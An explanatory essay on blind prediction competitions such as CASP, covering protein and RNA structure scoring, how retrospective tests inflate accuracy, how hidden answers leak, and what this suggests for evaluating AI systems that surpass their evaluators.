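# Blind prediction competitions such as CASP as models for evaluating superhuman AI systems

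## What is a blind prediction competition?

A blind prediction competition is a scientific test in which research groups submit predictions before they can see the correct answers, and other scientists then compare the predictions with those answers. The best-known is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Participants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules that laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not yet published. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XIV* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 round AlphaFold2, an AI system from DeepMind, matched the accuracy of experiment on about two-thirds of the protein targets.

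### Answers that nobody can judge by inspection

Most tests of AI systems rely on a person who knows the right answer or can at least recognise it. Such tests don't work when the examiners can neither solve the problems themselves nor check the system's answers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) asks how people can evaluate performance on tasks they cannot complete themselves, and finds no current approach entirely satisfactory.

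Anyone can see who won a chess game, so a run of games measures how strong a chess program is. It is harder to check whether a particular move was the best one available, because the program judges the position better than any human could. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to argue that people are poor stand-ins for the truth once a system surpasses them. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which ordinary benchmarks no longer register real improvement. In this regime, people can no longer do at least one of four things: reliably write questions that are hard enough, confirm a proposed reference answer, assess a long answer as a whole, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

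Both papers respond by looking for errors. Fluri and colleagues look for contradictions, such as a chess program that gives a position and its mirror image very different chances of winning. Marro and colleagues have AI models attack one another's answers, and people judge only narrow claims of error. Methods like these can show that an answer is wrong but, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge, not that it is right. The organisers of blind prediction competitions instead look for questions whose answers will be measured soon after the predictions are in.

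"Superhuman" usually means "better than people at the task", but a narrower sense is more useful for evaluation: a system is superhuman on a task when its evaluators can't judge its answers by inspection. This doesn't imply that the answers are good, since a bad method can also produce output that nobody can assess by looking at it. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), assessments in the early rounds of CASP focused on whether the methods were useful at all.

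### Proteins and how scientists measure them

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, typically a few hundred, drawn from twenty common kinds. Biochemists call each link in the chain a residue and write the protein's sequence as a string of letters, one per residue. The chain folds, and its folded shape largely determines what the protein does in the cell. A refolding experiment that Christian Anfinsen published in 1961 showed that, with some exceptions, the sequence alone encodes this shape.

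A protein's sequence determines its shape, but nobody can read the shape directly from the sequence. In *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) describe Cyrus Levinthal's calculation that a chain of 100 residues trying shapes at random would need about 10^52 years to find the right one, whereas most simple proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds. When they wrote, atom-by-atom physics simulations had folded only small proteins of roughly 10 to 80 residues. An expert can reject a predicted shape if atoms overlap or bonds bend at impossible angles, but a great many wrong shapes pass that check, and nothing visible distinguishes the shape the protein really adopts from the other physically sensible ones.

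Experiments can determine a protein's structure, and most use one of three methods. In X-ray crystallography, scientists grow a crystal of the protein and infer where its atoms are from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice, image them with a beam of electrons and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, they put the protein in a strong magnetic field and use radio signals from its atomic nuclei to work out which atoms are close together.

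Researchers deposit the resulting structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Determining a structure is slow and expensive. Wuyun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, counted about 210,000 proteins with structures in the archive, fewer than one for every thousand of the more than 250 million known sequences. This gap is the practical reason for wanting predictions. It also means that new measurements are always on the way, which a blind test needs.

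Predictors rarely start from the sequence alone. They may find a template, a known structure similar enough to the target to guide the prediction. A simple sequence comparison will usually find one if at least 30% or so of the residues match, and predictors can then model much of the target's shape on the template's. Predictors also build alignments, which stack the sequences of related proteins so that corresponding residues line up in columns. If two columns tend to change together across evolution, the two residues may touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would favor a matching change in the other. A target's difficulty therefore depends a good deal on what is already known about its relatives, and CASP has for most of its history reported results separately for targets with and without a detectable template.

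### One round, from offer to publication

A round begins when crystallographers, cryo-EM groups and NMR spectroscopists offer the organisers structures that they have just solved or expect to solve soon. Each molecule or complex that the organisers accept becomes a target. The organisers post its sequence on the CASP website and keep its structure secret under the competition's rules. For complexes of several chains in CASP16 (the 2024 round), they at first also withheld the number of copies of each chain, which a working biologist may not know either.

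After the organisers release a target, fully automatic programs, called servers, have 72 hours to return a structure. Other groups typically have three weeks, which leaves time for heavier computation and human intervention. However, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) remarked in the CASP13 overview, *Critical assessment of methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, that people by then seldom intervened. According to CASP's (2026) timetable for its seventeenth round, the organisers would release the first targets in the week of 27 April 2026 and the last by 31 July, and the modelling season would end on 31 August.

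Meanwhile, the laboratory finishes its work and hands over the coordinates of the atoms, which become the reference structure. Independent scientists, called assessors, score every prediction for that target against it. They may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and according to the 2019 description, they do not know who made each prediction. For CASP17, they had from August to October to do the assessment. Participants must describe their methods in an abstract. A group that doesn't submit one gets no talk at the conference and no recognition from the assessors.

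The next step is a conference, which CASP17 held in Rome in late November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including the one for single proteins. The organisers put the predictions and numerical results online shortly before the meeting. The assessors and some participants then publish fuller papers in a special issue of a journal, which in recent rounds has been *Proteins*.

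In the CASP16 round, 110 research groups from 22 countries used 200 methods and made over 128,000 submissions. The 101 experimental targets came from 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries. The laboratories determined 48 of the structures by X-ray crystallography, 49 by cryo-EM and two by NMR. The other two targets were flexible molecules for which the laboratories had indirect measurements but no atomic coordinates.

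Assessors judge a prediction mainly by comparing its computed coordinates with the measured ones. They therefore do not need to be able to predict structures themselves, and nobody in the process has to recognise a correct protein structure on sight. The result depends on the measurement and on the rule that scores the difference between the two structures. Expert inspection is still useful, for instance in explaining why a prediction failed, but it does not determine the result.

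### Three ways to score a predicted shape

The oldest rule is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. A computer first lays the predicted structure over the reference as closely as it can, a step called superposition. It then measures the distance d between each atom in the prediction and its counterpart in the reference, squares the distances, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

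The result is a typical error in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. For proteins, the calculation often uses only the alpha carbon of each residue, since these atoms together trace the backbone of the chain.

Squaring makes RMSD very sensitive to a few large errors. If a prediction places 90 of 100 residues within 1 Å of their true positions but leaves a loose tail of ten residues 20 Å away, its RMSD is about 6.4 Å. A prediction that misplaces all 100 residues by 6.4 Å has the same RMSD but is far less useful. In *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes*, Studer, Robin and colleagues (2025) point out that RMSD also covers only the atoms present in both structures, so residues missing from a prediction do not count against it.

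CASP's assessors have therefore used another score since 1998, the global distance test or GDT_TS. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* gives its tolerance for stray segments as the reason. GDT_TS counts how many residues are close enough, at four levels of strictness. For each cutoff of 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å, the program searches for the superposition that brings the most residues within that distance of their reference positions. The score is the average of the four percentages:

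GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 60 of a protein's 100 residues lie within 1 Å of their positions in the experimental structure, 80 within 2 Å, 95 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. A residue that is 20 Å out lowers the score no more than one that is 9 Å out. The prediction with the loose tail scores 90, while the uniformly bad prediction, on the same superposition, scores 25, about what a random structure gets.

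The scale runs from 0 to 100, and its landmarks are rules of thumb on which specialists differ somewhat:

| GDT_TS | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| 20–30 | Typical of a random structure |
| 50 | The chain probably follows the right overall path |
| 70 | The overall path is right, and many atomic details are beginning to be |
| 90 | The backbone is about as close to the reference as experimental error allows |

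The 2019 overview sets the threshold for a correct overall fold at about 50, while Bouatta and colleagues set it at 70 and count only scores above 95 as experimental accuracy. The figure of 90 comes from the CASP14 overview, where Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that errors and artefacts in the measurements make a score of 100 highly unlikely. They equate a score of 90 with a backbone RMSD of roughly 1.5 Å, and 80 with roughly 2.5 Å.

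GDT_TS can score a mostly correct prediction too low. Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts joined by a flexible link. If a prediction gets each part right but the angle between them wrong, no single superposition fits the whole protein. With two parts of equal size, the score can drop to around 50 even though nearly every local detail is correct. CASP usually splits such a protein into evaluation units that the assessors score separately. This was seldom necessary in CASP16, where 42 of the 54 units for single proteins were whole chains.

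The local distance difference test (lDDT) avoids the problem because it doesn't require superposition. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* describes the calculation. For each atom in the reference, the program lists the neighbours within 15 Å, excluding atoms of the same residue. It then checks whether the prediction reproduces each of those distances to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If two atoms are 10 Å apart in the reference and 11.5 Å apart in the prediction, the 1.5 Å error passes the 2 and 4 Å tests but fails the other two, so the pair scores 0.5. Averaging over neighbours, and then over atoms, gives a score from 0 to 1, which many authors multiply by 100.

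The standard version of lDDT includes every atom heavier than hydrogen, so it also measures the placement of side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. GDT_TS does not include these. However, a wrong angle between two distant parts of a protein hardly lowers the lDDT score, because few of the atom pairs it uses have one atom in each part. Assessors therefore use several scores together, and a group that leads on one may not lead on another.

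## Why was testing on known structures not enough?

A score such as RMSD can be calculated whether the reference structure is new or has been public for years. Before 1994, most developers tested their methods on proteins whose structures were already known. They ran their programs on the sequences and reported how well the output matched the known structures. Such a test is retrospective, because the answers were already available when the developers built or ran the method.

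Benner, Cannarozzi and colleagues (1997), in *Bona Fide Predictions of Protein Secondary Structure Using Transparent Analyses*, called testing on known structures "retrodiction" and objected that the literature usually called it prediction. They wrote that when papers in the late 1980s and early 1990s announced about 70% accuracy, the figure typically came from a retrospective test. It measured accuracy on secondary structure, a simpler description of a protein than its full shape. Much of a typical chain forms either helices or flatter, extended strands, and the methods labelled each residue as helix, strand or neither. The percentage of correct labels is known as Q3.

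### What researchers claimed before 1994

Claims about the full three-dimensional shape were bolder. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024) reports that researchers regularly claimed in computational papers to have solved the folding problem or some part of it. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) traces the optimism of the early 1990s to simulations of a simplified version of the chain and to threading, in which a program tries the target's sequence on each fold in a library of known ones and picks the best fit. Neither method did as well in practice as the papers had suggested, and some of the reported successes began to look like "postdictions" of structures that the predictors already knew.

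Researchers had run a few blind tests. In the 1970s, Georg Schulz and Brian Matthews ran well-known contests on two proteins, adenylate kinase and an enzyme from the T4 virus. Benner and colleagues report that, apart from the first contest, methods did much worse in such tests than they had on known structures. By 1992 the editors of *Trends in Biochemical Sciences* described fold prediction as "more a matter for soothsayers than scientists".

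John Moult trained as a protein crystallographer before he moved into computation, and he found the standards of his new field loose. He told Saplakoglu that people who build a protein inside a computer also write the rules that govern it, so when a realistic rule gives a bad result, they can replace it with one that works. He blamed this, rather than dishonesty, for the loose standards. In an interview with Hsu, Jang and Krishnapura (2021), *A Deep Dive into Modeling and Mechanisms*, he described CASP as a simple way to restore the rigour of experimental science.

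### How honest tests inflate accuracy

Nearly every prediction method contains numbers that its developers have fitted to known structures. If they test the method on the same structures, a good score may show only that the fit was close. The standard precaution is to divide the known structures into a development set and a test set, and often to repeat this with different divisions (cross-validation). Benner and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem. Developers still look at the test score to decide when to stop adjusting, so the test set influences the method even though the method was never fitted to it directly.

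A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a team has 20 variants of a method, all equally good, and each would label 60% of residues correctly over a very large number of proteins. On a single protein the score varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The team tries every variant on the same five proteins. The average of five scores has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant can be expected to score

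60 + 1.87 × 4.5 ≈ 68%.

On new proteins, the winner's score will go back to 60%. The effect is smaller for real variants because they tend to do well and badly on the same proteins. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain falls from about 8 points to 4. A larger test set also reduces the gain, but with 100 proteins and independent scores the winner still gains nearly 2 points. Benner and colleagues say that papers of the time typically cited gains of one to three points as evidence of a better method.

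The same thing happens if 20 laboratories test one variant each and only the best result is published. The selection occurs when researchers decide not to write up disappointing results and when referees prefer good ones. Illustrating a method with a few favourable proteins is the same kind of selection.

Even the scoring rule can leave room for choice. Laboratories measure the positions of atoms, and a program then assigns the start and end of each helix or strand. Benner and colleagues cite a comparison in which three such programs, given identical coordinates, agreed on only 63% of residues. A developer could score a prediction against all three and report only the most favourable result without stating anything false.

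Knowledge of the answer can also guide decisions that people make by hand. Measurements with polarised light had indicated that annexins, a family of proteins, consist largely of helices. Taylor and Geisow therefore set a standard program to favour helices, and it predicted every helix in the structure that crystallographers later determined, although it ran three of them together. With neutral settings, the program predicted a strand in place of one helix. Favouring helices was a fair use of the evidence because the structure was still unknown. But someone who had seen the structure could have made the same adjustment, thinking it was good judgement, and improved the prediction just as much.

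### What the first rounds found

Moult and three colleagues began collecting targets for a large blind test, and predictors worked on them from March to October 1994. *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) describes how the organizers obtained information on 33 proteins through personal contacts, mass emails and appeals at meetings. Laboratories did not finish some of the structures in time and published others with too little notice, which left 24 with at least one prediction. Thirty-five teams took part. Three independent groups of assessors, one for each category of prediction, had a month to judge the results before a meeting at Asilomar in California that December.

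Comparative modelling was the easiest category, because each target had a clear relative of known structure. Predictors submitted 34 models of seven targets. The overall fold was almost bound to be right, so the test was whether a model could improve on its template, and often it couldn't. Benner and colleagues describe six models of a human protein that shares about 35% of its residues with ribonuclease A, whose structure was known in fine detail. The predictors adjusted their models to lower the calculated energy, and all six ended up further from the true structure than unaltered ribonuclease A. One team judged its own accuracy "worse than expected" in *Confronting the problem of interconnected structural changes in the comparative modeling of proteins* (1995).

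The threading category covered targets with little or no sequence similarity to any known structure. Lemer, Rooman and Wodak (1995) assessed the category and counted 86 predictions from nine teams, while the organisers counted 66. They analysed the 44 predictions for the 11 targets that turned out to have a known fold. For nearly every target, at least one team recognised the fold, but each team succeeded on a different set of targets. Even teams that found the right fold usually matched the target's residues to the wrong positions in that fold, so their predictions were of little use as detailed models.

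Benner and colleagues pointed out that lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since with enough teams someone will be right about each target. But luck alone can't explain the best record. *Successful protein fold recognition by optimal sequence threading* (1995) reports the correct fold for five of nine chains, chosen from the few hundred folds then in the archive. The methods had some predictive power, but a biologist with a single protein would not have known which team to believe.

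In the third category, ab initio prediction, teams worked without a known structure as a guide. The organisers were prepared to count any significant resemblance to the real structure as a success. They received 29 three-dimensional predictions, and Lupas and colleagues describe the results for targets without detectable templates as essentially random. Some predictions of secondary structure were much better, and one was good enough to identify the overall fold of a large enzyme, although that fold is common and relatively easy to recognise. Four researchers whom the organisers considered important to this category submitted nothing.

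Moult and colleagues wrote that "plenty went wrong" and considered this the main value of the exercise. They also warned against using the results to condemn or praise particular groups. Some teams had predicted only one protein, and nobody had known how much effort the test deserved. They concluded more broadly that anyone who claims to have a predictive algorithm should have to demonstrate it in a blind test.

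The second round, in 1996, went somewhat better. Levitt (1997), who assessed threading, gave weight to correct alignment as well as to the choice of fold, because the first round had shown that alignment was the better guide to a good prediction. Lupas and colleagues quote another assessor as saying that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". The next three rounds brought further gains, mainly for targets with distant relatives of known structure. Progress then almost stopped from the fifth round, in 2002, until the twelfth, in 2016. Developers kept publishing new methods throughout, and researchers who relied on retrospective tests could easily have mistaken a series of small improvements for steady progress.

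### The same question about RNA

RNA, like a protein, is a chain, but it is made of nucleotides and folds largely by forming pairs between them. AlphaFold2's success with proteins in 2020 raised hopes that deep learning would also predict RNA structures well, and CASP added an RNA category in 2022. That round, CASP15, had few RNA targets, but the results suggested that deep learning was not yet effective for RNA.

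CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more confidence. Almost all the predictions were poor when no related structure could serve as a template, whatever the method, and these targets lowered the average for the whole category. The best deep learning entries did no better than traditional methods. The best single group, Vfold, combined the two and did better than AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2. The best scores showed no apparent improvement on CASP15.

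Predictors of RNA structure reproduced most of the standard Watson–Crick pairs, which hold the double-helical parts of the molecule together, but very few of the irregular pairs that help to shape the rest. For one target, the closest prediction included nearly all the standard pairs but none of the six irregular ones, and it added one that did not exist. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a shortage of training data, since the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

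The gap between targets with and without templates also shows how retrospective tests can mislead. A test set made up mostly of RNAs with known relatives would have made the methods look much better. Benner and colleagues had reported a similar gap for a program that predicted secondary structure by looking for similar sequences. Its Q3 was 87% when it found a true relative of the target and 63% when it didn't. A developer could therefore report any figure between the two, depending on the mix of proteins in the test.

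### What retrospective tests can still do

According to Benner and colleagues, critics of blind tests complained that nobody could reproduce predictions that relied on human judgement, and that predictions made one at a time would never be numerous enough for sound statistics. The second complaint is partly justified. If the difference between two methods varies from protein to protein with a standard deviation of 10 points, a true advantage of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with 20 targets but clear with 1,000. Only an archive of known structures can supply 1,000 targets at short notice. Retrospective tests are also inexpensive, and other researchers can repeat them exactly. Developers need to run such tests many times a week, and could hardly wait two years for each result from CASP.

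A careful retrospective test can also be accurate. Burkhard Rost and colleagues developed a neural network called PHD, which reached a Q3 of about 72% in cross-validated tests. They entered a revised version in the 1996 round of CASP, where it averaged 74% over 21 blind predictions. The earlier figure had not been inflated, but outsiders needed a blind test to see this.

Many developers of machine learning systems now train on structures published before a certain date and test on later ones, so the fitted parameters can't contain the test answers. CASP16's assessors ran a similar test after the competition, using AlphaFold 3 on the ligand targets, where the task is to predict how a small molecule such as a drug sits in a protein. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 averaged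 0.80 on a version of lDDT for ligands, while the best competitor averaged 0.69. The competitors could not have used AlphaFold 3 because no suitable version was public at the time. The assessors had the answers when they ran the program, but they had not built it, and they published their settings.

Splitting the data by date does not prevent selection bias. Developers who try 20 variants on the later structures and report the best score will inflate it just as they would on older structures, and the inflation grows as they reuse the test set. A recent structure may also resemble one that was already known. In the ligand test, all but one of the complexes had a similarity of between 0.3 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, to something already in the PDB. Blind targets can also resemble known structures, so in either kind of test it helps to report results separately for targets with and without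 close relatives.

Finally, a split by date depends on knowing when each answer became public. In February 2025, after presenting their results, Gilson and colleagues learned that five of their 25 structures of a coronavirus enzyme had been in the PDB well before the submission deadline. They removed the five and recalculated the scores.

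## Where do the hidden answers come from, and how do they leak?

CASP gets its hidden answers from outside research groups that were already going to determine a structure and are willing to keep it secret for a few extra weeks. Some of these structures leak, as the five coronavirus structures in CASP16 did. Even a target that hasn't leaked can be a weak test if a very similar structure has been public for years.

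### From the laboratory to the assessors

CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* for the 2026 round list three ways to offer a target. Laboratories can fill in a web form, email the organisers the sequence and expected publication date, or mark a structure as a "CASP target" when they deposit it in the PDB, which then notifies the organisers and withholds the entry for eight weeks. The organisers want only molecules whose structures someone is determining, because they need those structures to score the predictions. CASP's *Questions and Answers* refer biologists who just want a model of their protein to public prediction servers.

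Once the organisers have accepted a target, the laboratory must keep all structural information private until predictions close. This includes papers, preprints, PDB entries, conference abstracts and pictures on web pages, since a picture can reveal the overall fold. The laboratory must withhold the structure for at least four weeks after offering it and send the organisers the coordinates by the start of September. The organisers will keep the coordinates confidential after the assessment if necessary, but they prefer to show them to the predictors at the end of November.

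Laboratories want to publish, so the time for prediction can't be long. Servers get 72 hours, which is enough for a program but leaves little time for a person to correct it. Servers also have to finish first so that human groups can use their predictions as starting points. In the 2020 round, CASP published up to 20 server models two days after the server deadline, the 150 that looked best after four days and the rest after six. Human groups therefore had about 12 of their 21 days to work with the full set. For CASP17, human groups usually had two weeks. CASP planned a shorter window for RNA and DNA because laboratories can determine some of those structures quickly, and many RNA targets were open for only two days.

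In return, the organisers invite the laboratories to co-author papers in the journal issue on the round. The laboratories describe what their molecules do and which important features the predictors got right. Sometimes the predictions also help the laboratories. In *Target highlights in CASP14*, Alexander, Lepore and colleagues (2021) mention five targets whose structures the laboratories solved with the help of CASP models. But a laboratory racing a competitor to publish has an obvious reason not to take part.

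### How many targets arrive, and how many drop out

CASP obtained about 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds. In the early rounds, the organisers canvassed crystallography and NMR groups around the world. This was slow, because a group could typically offer only one target, and some laboratories did not finish in time. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the overview of the seventh round (2006), describes how structural genomics projects, which determined structures in bulk, changed this. These projects supplied more than half of the targets in the sixth round and the vast majority in the seventh.

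For the seventh round, the PDB agreed to hold structures from the largest of these projects for three weeks before releasing them. The laboratories had already solved them, so the organisers did not have to drop any targets from these projects because a structure was missing. Very few leaked, after leaks had been a particular problem in the sixth round. But the American programme that supplied many of these structures had ended by the 2016 round, and CASP again relies on dozens of separate laboratories.

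The figures for recent rounds come from *Target highlights in CASP13*, Alexander and colleagues' paper on CASP14, *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, and *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025). The information on the CASP16 cancellations comes from a presentation by Kryshtafovych, who runs much of the competition's data processing.

| Round | Structures offered | Laboratory groups | Cancellations |
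|---|---|---|---|
| CASP13 (2018) | 75 | 36 | 8, for lack of a structure or because structural information came out early |
| CASP14 (2020) | 65 | 39 | 8, for lack of a structure |
| CASP15 (2022) | 103 | 48 | 5, for lack of a structure |
| CASP16 (2024) | 103 | 56 | 3 for lack of a structure, 2 because of preprints, and 2 from the first stage of release only |

Such counts depend on what is treated as one target. The organisers split one of the 65 entries in CASP14 into ten targets, and *CASP14 data and statistics* (Kryshtafovych, 2020) counts 84 regular targets for the same round. Nine of these had no structure in time, the assessors cancelled five, and two went to a separate evaluation, which left 68.

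Recent rounds have lost more targets to missing structures than to known leaks. This is partly a consequence of good secrecy, because a structure that hasn't been determined yet can't be leaked. Laboratories usually deliver 40 to 50% of the structures when they offer the targets, according to Kryshtafovych, but in CASP16 they delivered only about 20%. The organisers had almost 80% by 1 August and about 95% by September, and the last structure arrived on 15 September, well into the assessment period.

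### How an answer gets out

The most direct leak happens when someone publishes the structure itself. Laboratories or their collaborators can easily have different ideas of what counts as public, and a preprint is enough to spoil a target. The PDB's hold guards against an early release from the archive, but not against a preprint or a conference talk.

Another laboratory may also publish the same structure, so a target can be lost even if the laboratory that offered it followed every rule. The organisers released M1370, a complex of an RNA and a protein, on 4 June 2026 and cancelled it the next day because another group's structure had come out, according to CASP's *Target List* (2026). As early as the seventh round, the organisers used an automatic system to track newly released structures, and *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities* reports that it led them to cancel targets.

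Organizers can cancel a leaked target only if someone notices the leak in time. No one noticed the leaks of the five coronavirus structures in time, but the assessors could still correct the results because they had kept a separate score for each target.

Partial information can leak too. A predictor who knows a complex's stoichiometry (how many copies of each chain it contains) has a much smaller problem to solve. The organisers cancelled the first stage of one CASP16 target because someone had accidentally disclosed its stoichiometry.

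The organisers can also give predictors incomplete or incorrect information about a target, and a low score on such a target is weak evidence about the methods. In CASP16 they had to re-release five ligand targets because the chemical formulas were wrong. They also re-released two targets that form long filaments, because hardly anyone had noticed that they were filaments. One of these was a human defensin, a small protein of the immune system. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its structure had phosphate ions trapped between the copies of the protein. Predictors did not know about the phosphates, and none found the right arrangement. For another target, the organisers asked for eight copies of a chain when the biological assembly has 24.

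### Releasing a target in stages

Until CASP16, the organisers always told predictors the stoichiometry of a complex. Laboratories often can't determine it without solving the structure, so the organisers were giving away part of the answer. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) reports that CASP16 asked for predictions without the stoichiometry for 30 of the 40 protein complexes, nine RNA complexes and three mixed ones. The rest came from laboratories that could not wait long enough for this.

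On day 0 the organisers published only the sequences. Servers had until day 3 to submit predictions, and human groups had until day 14. On day 14 the organisers released the target again with the stoichiometry, and human groups had until day 28 to submit new predictions. In a third stage, the organisers gave everyone about 8,000 models per target, from a project called MassiveFold, and another week to submit. The order matters because predictors can't forget what they have learned. Collecting each set of predictions before releasing more information let the organisers use one hidden structure for several tests.

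Many groups worked out the correct stoichiometry for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes with known structures. Large assemblies and complexes that differed from their known relatives remained difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that the models that groups ranked first improved notably once the organisers supplied the stoichiometry. Because groups also had two more weeks to work, some of that gain may have come from the extra time rather than the extra information. The MassiveFold models helped some of the weaker groups but generally did not raise the best scores.

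Withholding the stoichiometry also exposed a weakness in the scoring. The standard software matches each chain in the reference to the most similar chain in the prediction and ignores any predicted chains left over. A group that was unsure how two proteins fit together could have put several arrangements into one model and received the score of the best. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the prediction to the reference and kept the lower of the two scores.

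The organisers used stages differently for binding affinity, which is how tightly a ligand holds on to a protein. Predictors first ranked ligands without seeing the structures of the complexes. Their rankings agreed only moderately with experiment (Kendall's τ of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The organisers then gave them the experimental structures, but the predictions did not improve. Going by Kryshtafovych and colleagues' report, wrong structures can't have been the main reason why the rankings weren't more accurate.

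### Hidden answers that are easy to guess

One CASP14 target was a protein from the virus that causes chickenpox, bound to an antibody that blocks infection. Several structures of similar proteins from other herpesviruses were already public, so the five best servers reached a GDT_TS between 86 and 90 on the viral protein alone. But the best server's model was off by 3 to 5 Å at the places where the antibody attaches, which mattered most to the laboratory. No group placed the antibody correctly, yet the best models of the whole complex still had an lDDT of about 0.76 because the viral protein is much larger than the antibody fragments. Alexander and colleagues had to examine the parts separately to explain these scores.

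Relatives in the PDB are a form of leakage when a method has trained on them, because it can reproduce what it saw without learning anything that applies to new cases. The CASP16 overview cites a study of this problem, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025). The study tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, four deep learning programs that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. The PDB released all 2,600 complexes in the test set after 30 September 2021, when the programs' training data ended.

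The similarity score compares each test complex with the most similar one in the training data. It multiplies the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common by a measure of how well their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If the complexes share 80% of the pocket and the ligands overlap by 60%, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48 on a scale of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's RMSD was below 2 Å and an lDDT for protein-ligand contacts was above 0.8.

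All four programs did worse as similarity fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear. He writes that the success rate at similarities below about 80 is noticeably lower than the 80 to 90% that most papers on these methods report.

Unfamiliar complexes do not seem to be physically harder to predict. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the true shape of each protein and used it to put the ligand back, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data. The deep learning programs also tended to find the right pocket and model it well, but then put the ligand in the wrong position. For familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the closest training example worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, though nobody could do this in practice because choosing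 the closest example required knowing the answer. More data of the same kind did not help much. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries, and its training data included relatives of more of the test complexes, but it was no better on the unfamiliar ones.

An average over recent structures can hide all this, because most new structures resemble old ones. About 75% of the ligands in the study had a similarity above 50 to something in the training data. In PoseBusters, a widely used test set, the figure was 87%. Suppose a program succeeds on 80% of familiar complexes and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Its average would be

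0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5%

on the first mix and 73.5% on the second, although a chemist working on a new kind of molecule could expect only 30%.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* provides some evidence on the other side. It tested three programs on a single enzyme and found that they could accurately place ligands unlike those in their training data. In 489 structures, AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position 92% of the time, against 80% for conventional docking. This is a looser criterion than Škrinjar and colleagues used, and structures of the enzyme with other ligands were already public. The result therefore shows that the programs can place new ligands in a familiar pocket, but not that they can do so in a new one. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found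 in a separate benchmark that programs still struggle with new binding positions. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, reports the same of more recent programs.

CASP16 had this problem even though its answers were secret. Its ligand targets came from pharmaceutical companies that were refining compounds for well-known proteins, and the PDB already held those proteins and fragments of many of the compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the set relatively easy and warn that the results would probably not carry over to new molecules on new proteins. This matters less if prediction methods will mostly be used on familiar complexes. Walters notes that developers of the methods tend to think most drug discovery deals with such complexes, while many people in drug discovery think most of the effort goes into new ones.

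Similarity to public structures also doesn't reliably show how hard a target will be. For CASP16, Rebecca DuBois's laboratory offered three structures of the same piece of a respiratory virus, each bound to a different antibody. Five structures of that piece with other antibodies were already public. The best predictions of the contacts between the molecules scored 0.87 out of 1 on two of the targets but only 0.63 on the third. DuBois considered the length of the antibody's binding loop, the size of the contact area and the strength of binding, but could not explain the difference.

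### What laboratories choose to measure

CASP's targets are a biased sample of the molecules in nature, because laboratories choose proteins that interest them or their funders and that they have some hope of measuring. Proteins that never settle into a stable shape rarely appear. Cancellations may bias the sample further, since a structure that a laboratory can't finish by September is more likely to be difficult.

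A few suppliers can also provide a large share of the targets. In CASP7, four structural genomics centres each submitted more than 20 sequences. In CASP16, 189 of the 228 ligand complexes that remained after the assessors removed the leaked ones involved a single enzyme, autotaxin. A plain average over the 228 would mostly measure how well a method does on autotaxin.

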